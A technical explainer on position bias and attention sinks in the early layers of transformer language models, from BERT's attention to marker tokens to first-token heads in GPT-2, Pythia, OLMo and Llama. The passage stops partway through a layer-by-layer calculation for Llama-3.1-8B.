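# Position bias in the early layers of transformers and its effect on model outputs

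## How attention works and what position bias means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a transformer language model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the design for machine translation. The transformer's central operation is attention, in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions, more from some than from others. Anyone with access to the model can print these amounts as numbers, and Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could, as a side benefit, make models more interpretable.

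Much of this attention depends on a token's position and hardly at all on its content. For nearly any input, some of it goes to the first token, a separator or the preceding word. Position bias is the general name for such preferences. A model that favours certain positions may answer the same question differently when the options are reordered. Position bias also makes it harder to use attention to explain what a model did. The first few layers are an obvious place to look for the origin of the bias, because their output feeds every later layer. It is harder to determine whether bias found there affects the model's answer.

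### One token through one layer

In the text "The ferry left early because the tide", the last token is "tide", if we assume for simplicity that each word is one token. The model has a table with one row of numbers for every token in its vocabulary. The row for "tide" is its embedding, which has 512 numbers in the original transformer and several thousand in many later models. Each position in the text has a running vector called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Every layer adds to this vector twice, once from its attention heads and once from a small network called an MLP.

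Normalisation comes before each addition. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual operation, LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and similar models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. In both cases, the attention heads receive a copy of the vector at a standard size, while the residual stream keeps its original size.

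An attention head multiplies this copy by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Every other position gets its own three vectors from the same matrices. The head then scores each pair of positions by the dot product of query and key:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here i is the position that gathers, j is the position it gathers from, and d is the number of coordinates in the query. The division keeps the scores from getting too large. If the coordinates of both vectors are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that when d is large, the undivided scores would leave almost no gradient to train on.

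A function called softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

An attention weight is the share of attention, between 0 and 1, that one position gives to another, and the weights from one position sum to 1. Because of the exponential, modest differences in score produce large differences in weight: if one score is 2.9 higher than two equal scores, the weights are about 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The weights must sum to 1 even when no token is relevant, so a head always distributes the full weight among the tokens. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) attributes at least part of the attention that first tokens receive to this constraint.

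With the weights in hand, the head adds up the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight:

oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Another learned matrix, the output matrix, converts the result to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the results of all heads to the stream at "tide". *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends, from the value and output matrices, which determine what it transmits. A head can therefore attend strongly to a token but transmit almost nothing from it.

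The MLP, the last step in the layer, multiplies the normalised vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so information moves between positions only through attention. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "tide" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

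An attention map is the table of all attention weights of one head for one input. For the ferry sentence, the table has seven rows and seven columns, and each row sums to 1. Many studies average these tables over the heads of a layer, which can hide a head that differs from the others. Layer numbers start at 0.

### How order enters the computation

These formulas don't depend on word order. In layer 0, shuffling the first six words would not change the sum the head computes at "tide". Transformers get information about order from two additions, a mask and a positional encoding.

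The causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and to earlier positions. The model sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of 0. The mask lets the model compute the predictions for all positions of a text at once, because only tokens to the left can influence each prediction (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021, *Train Short, Test Long*).

Because of the mask, a raw total of attention received favours early positions even before the model has learned anything, which matters for everything measured with attention maps. Suppose four tokens have equal scores throughout. The first position gives all its weight to itself, the second splits its weight equally between two tokens, the third among three and the fourth among four. The first token then receives 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.08 of the 4 units of attention in the map, and the last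 token receives 0.25. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that stacking layers strengthens this bias in a simplified network made only of attention.

A positional encoding is the device that tells the model about token order. The oldest of the three in common use is a learned vector for each position, which the model adds to the embedding:

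xᵢ = E(tᵢ) + pᵢ

E(tᵢ) is the embedding of the token at position i, and pᵢ is the vector for that position. Vaswani and colleagues compared learned vectors with fixed ones built from sines and cosines and found nearly identical results. The position vector enters the residual stream before the first layer, so it can affect queries, keys and values. A model that uses learned vectors has none for positions beyond the longest text it trained on.

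ALiBi, the method of Press and colleagues, leaves the embeddings alone and subtracts a penalty from the score:

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d − m(i − j)

The slope m differs from head to head and stays fixed during training. For eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256. At a distance of ten tokens, the steepest head subtracts 5 from the score, which shrinks a token's weight relative to the current one by a factor of about 150. The gentlest head subtracts 0.04, which barely changes the weight. ALiBi therefore builds a preference for nearby tokens into the model.

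RoPE, short for rotary positional encoding, is the usual choice in modern language models. It splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and treats every pair as an arrow in a plane. The model rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to its position: iθ for the query and jθ for the key. A dot product depends only on the lengths of two arrows and the angle between them, so each pair adds

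|q| |k| cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

to the score before the division by √d, where φ is the angle from key to query before rotation. The absolute positions drop out and only i − j remains. Each pair has its own speed θ, from 1 radian per token for the fastest to roughly 1/10,000 for the slowest in the standard setting.

Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) show in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that RoPE makes attention fade with distance only under special conditions, such as when all entries of the queries and keys are the same number. Many descriptions of RoPE list this fading as one of its effects, an argument that goes back to its inventors. With random queries and keys, the expected score is 0 at every distance. The paper also proves that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the weight peak at exactly that distance. In Gemma 7B,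 an open model from Google, the researchers found a head in the first layer that attends to the previous token almost regardless of content. RoPE makes such a head possible, but whether a model has one depends on its training.

### Position bias and the attention sink

Some positions hold marker tokens, which mark boundaries rather than carry text. BERT, a 2018 Google model without a causal mask, uses two kinds. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) describes how preprocessing puts a CLS token at the start of the input and a SEP token at the end, with further SEP tokens between separate texts. For many text-generating models, the input begins instead with a beginning-of-sequence token, BOS. Because BOS is in the same position in every input, it is hard to distinguish a preference for the marker from a preference for the position.

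Position bias is a systematic preference for certain positions, regardless of the content there. Primacy is bias towards the start of the input, and recency is bias towards the end. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measure primacy as the share of total influence that falls on the first 20% of positions, and recency as the share that falls on the last 20%. With no bias, both shares would be 0.20. To keep content from affecting the measurement, they slide a window along the text so that every word passes through every position.

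Other researchers define position bias by the model's answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. They placed the correct option of every question at A, then at B, C and D, and measured the bias as the gap between the best and worst accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, the gap was 56.9 points when the prompt included five solved examples and asked for a direct answer. It fell to 5.5 points when the examples also included reasoning. Both runs used the same network, mask and positional encoding, so the architecture alone does not determine how much position affects the answer. Because option A always came first in the list, the test cannot separate a preference for the letter from a preference for the position.

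The most conspicuous position bias inside the network is the attention sink, a position (usually the first) that draws a large share of attention regardless of content. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the first token frequently receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. Under the survey's definition, a sink must also contribute little information, and an attention map cannot show how much information a token contributes.

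### How a large weight can carry little

The gap between weight and contribution is easiest to see in an example. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that a head's output is a sum of vectors, each of which has a length as well as a weight, and they used this to reassess BERT's attention to its marker tokens. Suppose a head gathers from three tokens:

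| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Contribution (weight × length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Second token | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Third token | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The most attended token contributes least, and the head's total output is also small. Its length can't exceed the sum of the contributions, 0.29, whereas three value vectors of length 2 could have produced an output of length 2. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same inequality to argue that attending to short value vectors approximates doing nothing, because it leaves the residual stream almost unchanged.

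*Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares the length of the value vector at the sink with that of a typical one in the same head and finds median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 across five open models. The ratio in the example is at the bottom of that range. The first token has 18 times the weight of either other token, so it contributes the least only if its value vector is more than 18 times shorter than theirs. A short value vector always reduces a sink's contribution, but not always enough to offset its weight. At a ratio of 0.30, the first token's contribution would be 0.54, still by far the largest of the three, and its share would be 73% instead of the 90% in the map.

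A token's contribution also depends on the direction of its value vector. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) multiply the attention weight by the relative length of the value vector and by the cosine of the angle between that vector and the head's output. The result is negative for a token whose vector points away from the output. If the second and third vectors in the example point the same way and the first, the sink's, points the opposite way, the output has length 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.11, so the sink cancels almost half of what the other tokens supply. The effect is smaller in measured sinks, whose cosines in *Geometric Analysis* are only slightly negative. Cunningham and Muça Cirone still conclude that sinks actively suppress information, contrary to the common view that they are harmless dumping grounds for attention.

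They also tested which measure best identifies the tokens a model needs. In four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they set the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Raw attention weights did worst of the four measures. This ranking applies to ordinary tokens. The main test left out sinks because deleting them distorts the results for the weight-based measures.

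### Maps, gradients and interventions

Showing where attention goes, what information it moves and whether it changes the output takes three different kinds of evidence. An attention map shows exactly where attention goes for a given input, but it leaves out the value vectors and MLPs, so it can't show the other two. Attention rollout, which multiplies the maps of successive layers, also leaves out the value vectors and MLPs.

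Gradients give a better measure of what attention contributes to the prediction than attention weights alone, because they also account for the value vectors, the MLPs and the normalisation. Gradient attribution estimates a position's influence from how fast the predicted token's score would change if the vector at that position changed slightly. Often the method multiplies this rate by the vector itself. The result shows how much a position influences the prediction, but not what information it contributes. It can also underestimate an important token if a tiny change to that token's vector doesn't affect the score. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the rates along a path from an empty input to the real one. Rahimi and colleagues apply a related method to the vectors inside each layer.

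To find out whether a component affects the output, researchers have to change the component and measure the result. Ablation sets a component, such as the output of one head, to zero or to its average value. Patching replaces the component's value with its value on a different input. Both methods give causal evidence, but a null result does not prove that a component is unimportant. Two heads may do the same job, in which case the effect appears only when both are removed (Kadem and Zheng, 2026, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*). A large effect can also mislead, because a head's output may never be zero in normal use.

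The size of the effect can depend on the choice of intervention. In the three-token example, setting the first token's value vector to zero removes a contribution of 0.09 and leaves the other two at 0.10 each. Masking the first token causes a far larger change because softmax redistributes its weight of 0.90 to the other two tokens. Their weights rise from 0.05 to 0.50 each, and their contributions rise from 0.10 to 1.00 each.

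## BERT's attention to its marker tokens

Researchers first mapped attention to marker tokens in detail in BERT. Google trained this model on 3.3 billion tokens of English to fill in hidden words and to judge whether the second half of an input really followed the first. Because BERT has no causal mask, every token would receive the same total attention if all scores were equal. Any preference for a marker must therefore be learned.

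*What Does BERT Look At?* studies the base version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia. Each segment was at most 128 tokens long and consisted of two consecutive paragraphs, so it contained one CLS token and two SEP tokens. The paper does not state whether its layer numbers start at 0 or 1, so its layer 5 may be layer 4 when counting from 0.

### Neighbours, markers and punctuation

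Four of BERT's heads (in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8) gave on average more than half of their attention to the previous token. Five others (two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6) gave more than half to the next token, which a causal mask would prevent. Six of these nine heads are in layers 1 to 4. Other heads in the lower layers spread their attention widely, typically giving any single word at most 10%, so their output was roughly a blend of the whole segment.

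Marker tokens and punctuation received the largest shares of attention, often more than half of a head's total. Heads in early layers attended to CLS, those in middle layers to SEP, and those in deep layers to periods and commas. In layers 6 to 10, SEP alone received over half of all attention. If attention were spread evenly, the two SEP tokens in a 128-token input would receive 1/64 of it, so their actual share was more than 32 times as large. The pattern was similar in a lower-case version of BERT, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

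*Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) reports that after further training on specific tasks, BERT's earlier layers still tended to attend to CLS and its later layers to SEP in every task examined. Some heads attended more to nouns or negations after this training, but their weights on those words were negligible compared with those on the markers. BERT therefore probably acquired this pattern in its original training.

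Attention to SEP is not purely a position bias. The middle SEP moves with the length of the first paragraph, so a head can't locate it by attending to a fixed position. But the final SEP is always at the end, and the attention totals combine both SEPs. CLS, like BOS, is always first, so the attention maps don't show whether heads attend to the token itself or to its position.

### The gradient test

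More than 90% of the attention from SEP went to the two SEP tokens. This is evidence against one possible explanation of why heads attend to SEP, that it collects a summary of its paragraph for other heads to use. If it did, heads should attend broadly to the paragraph when they update the vector at SEP.

A different explanation came from heads with a recognisable function. In one head in layer 8, the direct object of a verb attends to that verb. This head identified the correct verb for 86.8% of the objects in a set of annotated newspaper text, compared with 40.0% for the best rule based on a fixed distance. Words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP in this head. The researchers proposed that a token attends to SEP when the head's function doesn't apply to it, and that this attention works as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

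To test this idea, the researchers estimated how much BERT's predictions would change if its attention to SEP changed. For each attention weight, they computed the rate at which the loss, which measures how badly the model fills in hidden words, changes when that weight changes slightly. They then compared the size of this rate, ignoring its sign, layer by layer for SEP, for periods and commas, and for other tokens.

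The formula for a head's output shows what makes the rate large or small. Let f(xⱼ) be the value vector of token j after the output matrix. The head adds aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ) to the residual stream at position i. If the weight rises by a tiny amount ε and nothing else changes, the head's output moves by ε f(xⱼ). The rate is therefore

∂L/∂aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

where gᵢ describes how sensitive the loss is to the head's output at position i. A small rate can mean that f(xⱼ) is short or that it points in a direction that barely affects the loss. It can also mean that the head's output at that position hardly matters at all.

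BERT's attention to SEP becomes high in layer 5, and from that layer onwards the gradients for SEP are very small. So in the layers where BERT attends to SEP most, small changes in this attention hardly affect the predictions, as one would expect if SEP is where heads attend by default. The evidence is weaker for the earliest layers, which attend more to CLS, because the paper gives no separate gradient result for that token.

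### From weight to length

A year later, Kobayashi and colleagues reanalysed 992 segments from the same Wikipedia data. They wrote the transformed value vector as

f(x) = (xV + b)O

where x is the token's vector as it enters the layer, V and b turn it into a value vector, and O is the output matrix. Their measure of a token's contribution is the length of the weighted vector:

‖aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = aᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

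CLS, SEP, periods and commas again had large attention weights, but the lengths of their contributions were generally small. For SEP, large weights tended to go with short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and vector length (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship). The correlation was −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The CLS figure pools all layers, so it does not show how well this pattern holds in the early ones.

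The matrices cause most of the differences in the length of f(x). BERT normalises its vectors at the end of each layer, and the lengths of x vary by only about 12% around their average. The lengths of f(x) vary by about 22%, and much more in some heads. In one head in layer 1, counting from 0, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

BERT also gives common words shorter transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its transformed vector was 0.75, or 0.69 with the markers, periods and commas excluded. Attention weights had almost no correlation with rarity over the full vocabulary (0.06). SEP and CLS are among the 50 most frequent tokens in BERT's training data, so their vectors may be short partly because the tokens are common rather than because they mark boundaries.

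Translation allows a better check than BERT does, because researchers can compare a model's attention with a reference list of which words correspond, whereas no reference shows how much each token really contributes in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German-to-English model and matched each English word to the German word with the largest weight, or with the largest weighted length. Using weighted length reduced the alignment error rate from 68.5% to 60.4% on average across layers, and from 29.8% to 25.0% in the best layer. This was mainly because the end-of-sentence marker often had a large weight but a short transformed vector.

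These results show that a large attention weight can carry little information. They are not fully independent of the gradient test, because the gradient is gᵢ · f(xⱼ), and a short f(xⱼ) tends to make it small regardless of what the later layers do. The gradient also leaves out the size of the weight itself, while the length leaves out the vector's direction and everything that happens after the head. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's measure includes direction, but they tested it only on models with a causal mask.

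### What a small gradient leaves open

The gradient describes a tiny change in one weight while all the others stay fixed, but in a working head any weight that SEP loses goes to other tokens. If a share δ moves from SEP to another token k, the change in the loss is approximately

ΔL ≈ δ gᵢ · (f(xₖ) − f(x_SEP))

Suppose the gradient is 0.01 for SEP and 0.50 for the other token. Going by the SEP gradient alone, moving 0.4 of the attention weight from SEP to the other token would change the loss by 0.004. The formula gives 0.4 × 0.49, or 0.196, which is 49 times as much. Almost all of the change comes from the token that gains the weight. This figure is still approximate, because the shift is large and the later layers are not linear. The small gradients in BERT therefore don't show that the model could do without SEP.

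*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) studied vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Like BERT, these models have a CLS token and no causal mask, and CLS draws the most attention in the early layers. For sinks with very short value vectors, setting those vectors to zero changed the final patch representations very little, but removing the attention to the same sinks, which shifts the weight to other tokens, was much more disruptive.

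Other sinks in the same models, mostly in deeper layers, had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same vector to every patch. Setting these value vectors to zero changed the representations substantially, so these sinks did more than absorb unused attention. Swapping in the sink's vector from a different image had a much smaller effect, so most of their contribution was not specific to the image. The two kinds of sink look alike on an attention map, though gradients or vector lengths can help to tell them apart. The result for SEP in BERT may not hold for markers in other encoders.

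If heads attend to SEP because they have no other way to do nothing, a model with a more direct way to do nothing should rely less on SEP. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) tested this in *Quantizable Transformers* by retraining BERT. They had noticed a head in a late layer that put almost all its weight on SEP, periods and commas, all of which had small value vectors. Softmax never produces a weight of exactly 0, so a head can give the other tokens almost no weight only if the scores differ greatly. They argued that this pushes earlier parts of the network to produce extreme values, most of which occurred at SEP, periods and commas.

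They replaced softmax with a clipped version:

aᵢⱼ = clip(1.03 · softmax(sᵢ)ⱼ − 0.03, 0, 1)

Here sᵢ is the list of scores from position i, and clipping turns any negative result into 0. Weights below about 0.029 therefore become 0. In an input of 128 tokens, a head could spread its attention evenly, at about 0.008 per token, and every weight would become 0, so the head would take in no information. After retraining, the largest values in the network fell from about 735 to 20. BERT's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved slightly from 4.49 to 4.41. The idea of the resting head predicts this outcome, although these numbers measure extreme values and prediction error rather than attention to SEP.

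### Newer encoders

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated either the gradient test or the length analysis on a newer text encoder. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* still bases its description of BERT-type models on early diagnostic studies. More recent papers confirm parts of the attention pattern. *JTCSE* (2025), a paper on sentence embeddings, again found that BERT-like models focus on SEP or final punctuation in deeper layers. It treats this as a defect because many embedding systems use the CLS vector to represent the whole sentence.

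*What are you sinking?* (2025) reports that the concentration of attention on sinks in the first layer is 32% in BERT-base and 28% in XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual encoder. Models with a causal mask typically reach 80 to 90% by the same measure.

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) is the closest work on a modern encoder. It examines a model that chooses between answer options and is built on ModernBERT, a recent redesign of BERT. Each option has a name and a description, and a mask token in front of it serves as its marker. In layer 0, these markers gave 87.7% of their attention to themselves and one another. Early concentration on markers therefore also appears in a newer design, but the figure covers only attention from the markers, not from ordinary words.

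Khan and colleagues also replaced the output of each of the model's 448 heads with its average, one head at a time. The effect on the model's preference for an option's name was uncorrelated (0.01) with how much attention the head gave to the name. When they instead blocked attention to the names in groups of four layers, the correlation was 0.73, though it is based on only 13 overlapping groups. The experiment concerns option names, so it does not test whether heads are inactive when they attend to markers.

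Diffusion language models provide better evidence about vector length. Like BERT, these large text generators learn to fill in hidden tokens and have no causal mask. They start from a row of mask tokens and replace them with text over many steps. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) found sinks on mask tokens, white space and punctuation, often at positions that changed from step to step. According to *One Token Is Enough*, value vectors at sinks in the diffusion model LLaDA average 2.36 in length, compared with 7.60 for ordinary tokens. In Dream, another diffusion model, the averages are 3.15 and 7.79.

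Rulli and colleagues also blocked attention to LLaDA's sinks while the model solved school mathematics problems. Blocking the strongest sink in each head lowered accuracy only from 76% to 75%. Blocking the top five lowered it to 73%, and blocking the top ten lowered it to 55%. The strongest sink was apparently not essential as long as enough others remained.

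## What the first two layers attend to in language models

In BERT, heads in the early layers attend to CLS, the marker at the start of every input. The first layers of text-generating models mostly lack this bias toward the start of the input. In GPT-2 and in three newer models with about 1 billion active parameters, the first two layers attend mainly to nearby or related tokens. Llama 3 is an exception, but only when its input begins with BOS.

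### Position and content in GPT-2's first layer

GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding. In layer 0 no earlier layer has mixed the two, so each attention score breaks up into parts that come from tokens and parts that come from positions. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, derived this split for the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads:

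√d · sᵢⱼ = (eᵢWeⱼ + eᵢWpⱼ + pᵢWeⱼ + pᵢWpⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ) + (b·eⱼ + b·pⱼ) / σⱼ

Here e is a token's embedding and p is its position vector. W combines the head's query and key matrices, and b comes from a constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. LayerNorm divides the vectors at i and j by their standard deviations, σᵢ and σⱼ. The formula leaves out terms that are the same for every j, because adding a constant to all scores doesn't change the softmax output.

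For a fixed attending position i, three of the six terms contain pⱼ and three contain eⱼ. Softmax takes the exponential of the score, which turns a sum into a product, so the attention weight is

aᵢⱼ = πⱼcⱼ / Σₗ πₗcₗ

The content factor cⱼ comes from the terms with eⱼ. The position factor πⱼ comes from the terms with pⱼ, scaled so that its values sum to 1. Together, the πⱼ values form the head's positional kernel, which is the set of attention weights the head would have if every position held the same token. If three tokens have kernel values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and equal content factors, the kernel values are also the attention weights. If the first token's content factor is instead ten times that of each other token, its weight rises to 0.53.

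The six-term sum is exact, but the two factors are not perfectly separate because the divisor σⱼ depends on both the token and the position. In practice, σⱼ varies little except at the first position, so the kernel is a close approximation at all later positions.

The 12 heads of layer 0 have three kinds of kernel:

| Kernel | Heads | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp local decay | 3, 4, 7 | Mostly the last 5 tokens |
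| Slow decay | 0, 1, 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | Roughly the last 50 tokens |
| Near uniform | 5, 11 | The whole text |

A kernel's reach can be summarised as 1 / Σⱼ πⱼ², which equals m for a kernel spread evenly over m tokens and about 2.2 (1 / 0.46) for the three-token example. Local kernels are common in layers 2 and 3. Layer 1 has more slow and near-uniform kernels than they do, and many of its heads follow their kernels almost regardless of content. The split between position and content is only a rough guide after layer 0, because the residual stream then mixes tokens and positions.

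None of the three kinds singles out the start of the text. Kamoda and colleagues found that two of the terms in the formula favour close tokens. The term b·pⱼ rises almost steadily with j, so later tokens get higher scores. Because the causal mask removes everything after the current token, the highest remaining scores go to the tokens just before it. The effect resembles ALiBi's distance penalty, although GPT-2 learned it. The term pᵢWpⱼ oscillates but is also high for nearby positions. Softmax almost eliminates the oscillation and concentrates the weight on the closest tokens.

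Content can still outweigh this bias. In web text, the position terms closely predicted head 7's attention from position 500, but not head 1's, because head 1 strongly favours earlier copies of the current token. Its token term ranges from about −50 to 100, compared with −40 to 0 for the wave-like position term.

Head 7's attention depends on both token and position. GPT-2 splits "sapiens" into "sap" and "iens", and a model must put such pieces together before it can use the word. For "iens", head 7's token term is highest for "sap" and "Al" (as in "Aliens") out of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each head's token term picks out common two-token sequences, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Head 7 scored 0.88 and head 1 scored 0.40. Because head 7's kernel is local, the matching piece it attends to is likely to be a neighbour rather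 than the same token elsewhere in the text.

Six of the slow-decay heads (all except head 1) instead combine to supply an average of roughly the last 50 tokens, weighted toward the most recent. Neurons in the layer's MLP can use this average to detect the topic, language or style. One of these neurons distinguishes Commonwealth from American English by adding up evidence from spellings and other tokens, whose exact order matters little.

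GPT-2's layer 0 has one mechanism that favours the first token. That token's position vector has an unusually high variance, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. If the original attention score is negative, this division moves it closer to zero, which raises it. For example, dividing −6 by 3 gives −2, and the exponential of −2 is about 55 times that of −6. The first position gets this advantage whichever token is there. But the scores of nearby tokens grow as the text gets longer, and Kamoda and colleagues found that by position 500 they can outweigh this advantage.

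### How a head finds the previous token

A previous-token head gives most of its attention to the token just before the current one. By a looser definition, 69 of GPT-2's 144 heads count as previous-token heads, because they give the previous token more attention on average than any other relative position. Few of them attend almost only to that token. The previous token gets about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined in head 3 of layer 3, and about a hundred times as much in head 11 of layer 4.

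Head 2 of layer 2 is an imprecise previous-token head. Its attention scores rise towards later positions, and the causal mask removes the future ones. The current token would then score highest, but the head also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, so the previous token usually scores highest instead. As expected from this mechanism, such heads attend less reliably to the previous token when it is identical to the current one.

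One experiment tested where the precise head in layer 4 gets its information. Averaging GPT-2's position vectors in groups of ten made neighbouring positions indistinguishable but hardly changed the head's attention. The same averaging noticeably changed heads 4 and 7 in layer 0, two of the three heads with local kernels. A second intervention blocked attention to the previous position at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3, which disrupted the layer-4 head. The layer-4 head therefore relies more on signals from earlier attention layers than on the exact position vectors.

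This head can also affect the output. Given a prompt to repeat a string, GPT-2 gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. Redirecting the head's attention and doubling its output made "pirate" the most likely word, at 65%. The doubling exaggerates the head's normal influence, but the experiment shows that the model uses the head's signal when copying text.

RoPE models have no position vectors in the residual stream, but they can form previous-token heads even earlier. Barbero and colleagues found one in the first layer of Gemma 7B. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) looked for these heads in three models with about 1 billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Each model has eight or nine strong previous-token heads, concentrated in layers 0 to 3. As in GPT-2, however, the strongest one comes after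 the first two layers. It is in layer 3 in Pythia, layer 11 in OLMo and layer 8 in OLMoE.

Xu also set the outputs of these previous-token heads to zero and tested how often the models completed "A B … A" with B. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0 in Pythia, from 1.00% to 0 in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. When random heads were removed from the same layers instead, accuracy was 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30%, respectively. The effect is clearest in Pythia. In OLMoE, removing random heads also caused much of the drop. The results suggest that copying depends on previous-token heads, but they are a poor measure of how much, because the starting accuracies are very low and the control figures are identical to those for another test that removed only three or four heads.

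### Three models without early first-token heads

GPT-2's local bias doesn't rule out a first-token preference in newer models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed the same three models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, through training. Xu planned to sample ten checkpoints per model but sampled only eight for OLMoE. The first Pythia checkpoint is almost untrained. The last checkpoints come after 300 billion tokens for Pythia, about 3 trillion for OLMo and 5 trillion for OLMoE.

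Each model processed 2,000 sequences of 256 random tokens. In every sequence, the last token repeated an earlier one, so that the same data could also test copying. For each head, Xu measured how much attention the last position gave to six kinds of target, including the first token, the previous token and the current token itself. The companion paper defines a head's selectivity for a target as

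selectivity = attention to the target / (1 / (T − k))

where T is the number of tokens and k the number of target positions. A head belongs to the class with its highest selectivity, provided that this is at least 30. For the first token of a 256-token sequence, the minimum weight is 30/255, or about 0.12.

This formula limits selectivity to 255, but Xu reports a first-token value of 585. Xu probably divided by the average weight on the other positions instead of by a fixed number. In that case the minimum weight would be about 0.105, which hardly changes the test.

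In all three models, Xu found no first-token heads in layers 0 and 1 at any checkpoint. Later layers acquired many:

| Model and training tokens | Layers 0–1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layers 5–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 6 billion | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 14 of 88 |
| Pythia, 21 billion | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 31 of 88 |
| Pythia, 300 billion | 0 of 16 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 66 of 88 |
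| OLMo, 117 billion | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 9 of 16 | 7 of 176 |
| OLMo, 264 billion | 0 of 32 | 11 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 143 of 176 |
| OLMo, 3 trillion | 0 of 32 | 14 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 161 of 176 |

First-token heads emerged in the middle layers rather than spreading upwards from the bottom. In Pythia, they first appeared in layers 6 to 8 and 10 to 14. In OLMoE, they first appeared in layers 7 to 10, 12 and 13, and layer 2 had none until about halfway through training. OLMo fits this pattern less well because its early first-token heads were mostly in layers 3 to 5 of 16, but its layer 2 still had none at 117 billion tokens.

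Xu concludes that layers 0 and 1 lack first-token heads because of the architecture rather than training. The pattern persists over trillions of tokens, which supports this conclusion, but the earliest checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo do not support it, because at that stage no layer in either model had any first-token heads. There is also only one training run per model. The absence of first-token heads does not mean that early heads ignore the first token, since a head that gives it a weight of 0.20 counts as a previous-token head if the previous token gets 0.25.

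### Llama with and without BOS

In Llama 3, heads in the first two layers attend to the start of the input as long as it begins with the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several models on web text of up to 64 tokens, both with BOS at the start and with the text alone. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token's attention score exceeded 0.3.

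Removing BOS reduced the share of heads with a sink only from 93.69% to 89.40% over all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. This average doesn't show which layers changed. Peng and colleagues also give averages that leave out layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on, from which the share for each early layer can be calculated.

With BOS, the average is 93.69% over layers 0 to 31, 95.52% over layers 1 to 31 and 95.39% over layers 2 to 31. An average multiplied by its number of layers gives the total, and the difference between two successive totals is the share for one layer:

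- Layer 0: 32 × 93.69 − 31 × 95.52 = 36.96%
- Layer 1: 31 × 95.52 − 30 × 95.39 = 99.42%

Without BOS, the three averages are 89.40%, 92.28% and 95.35%:

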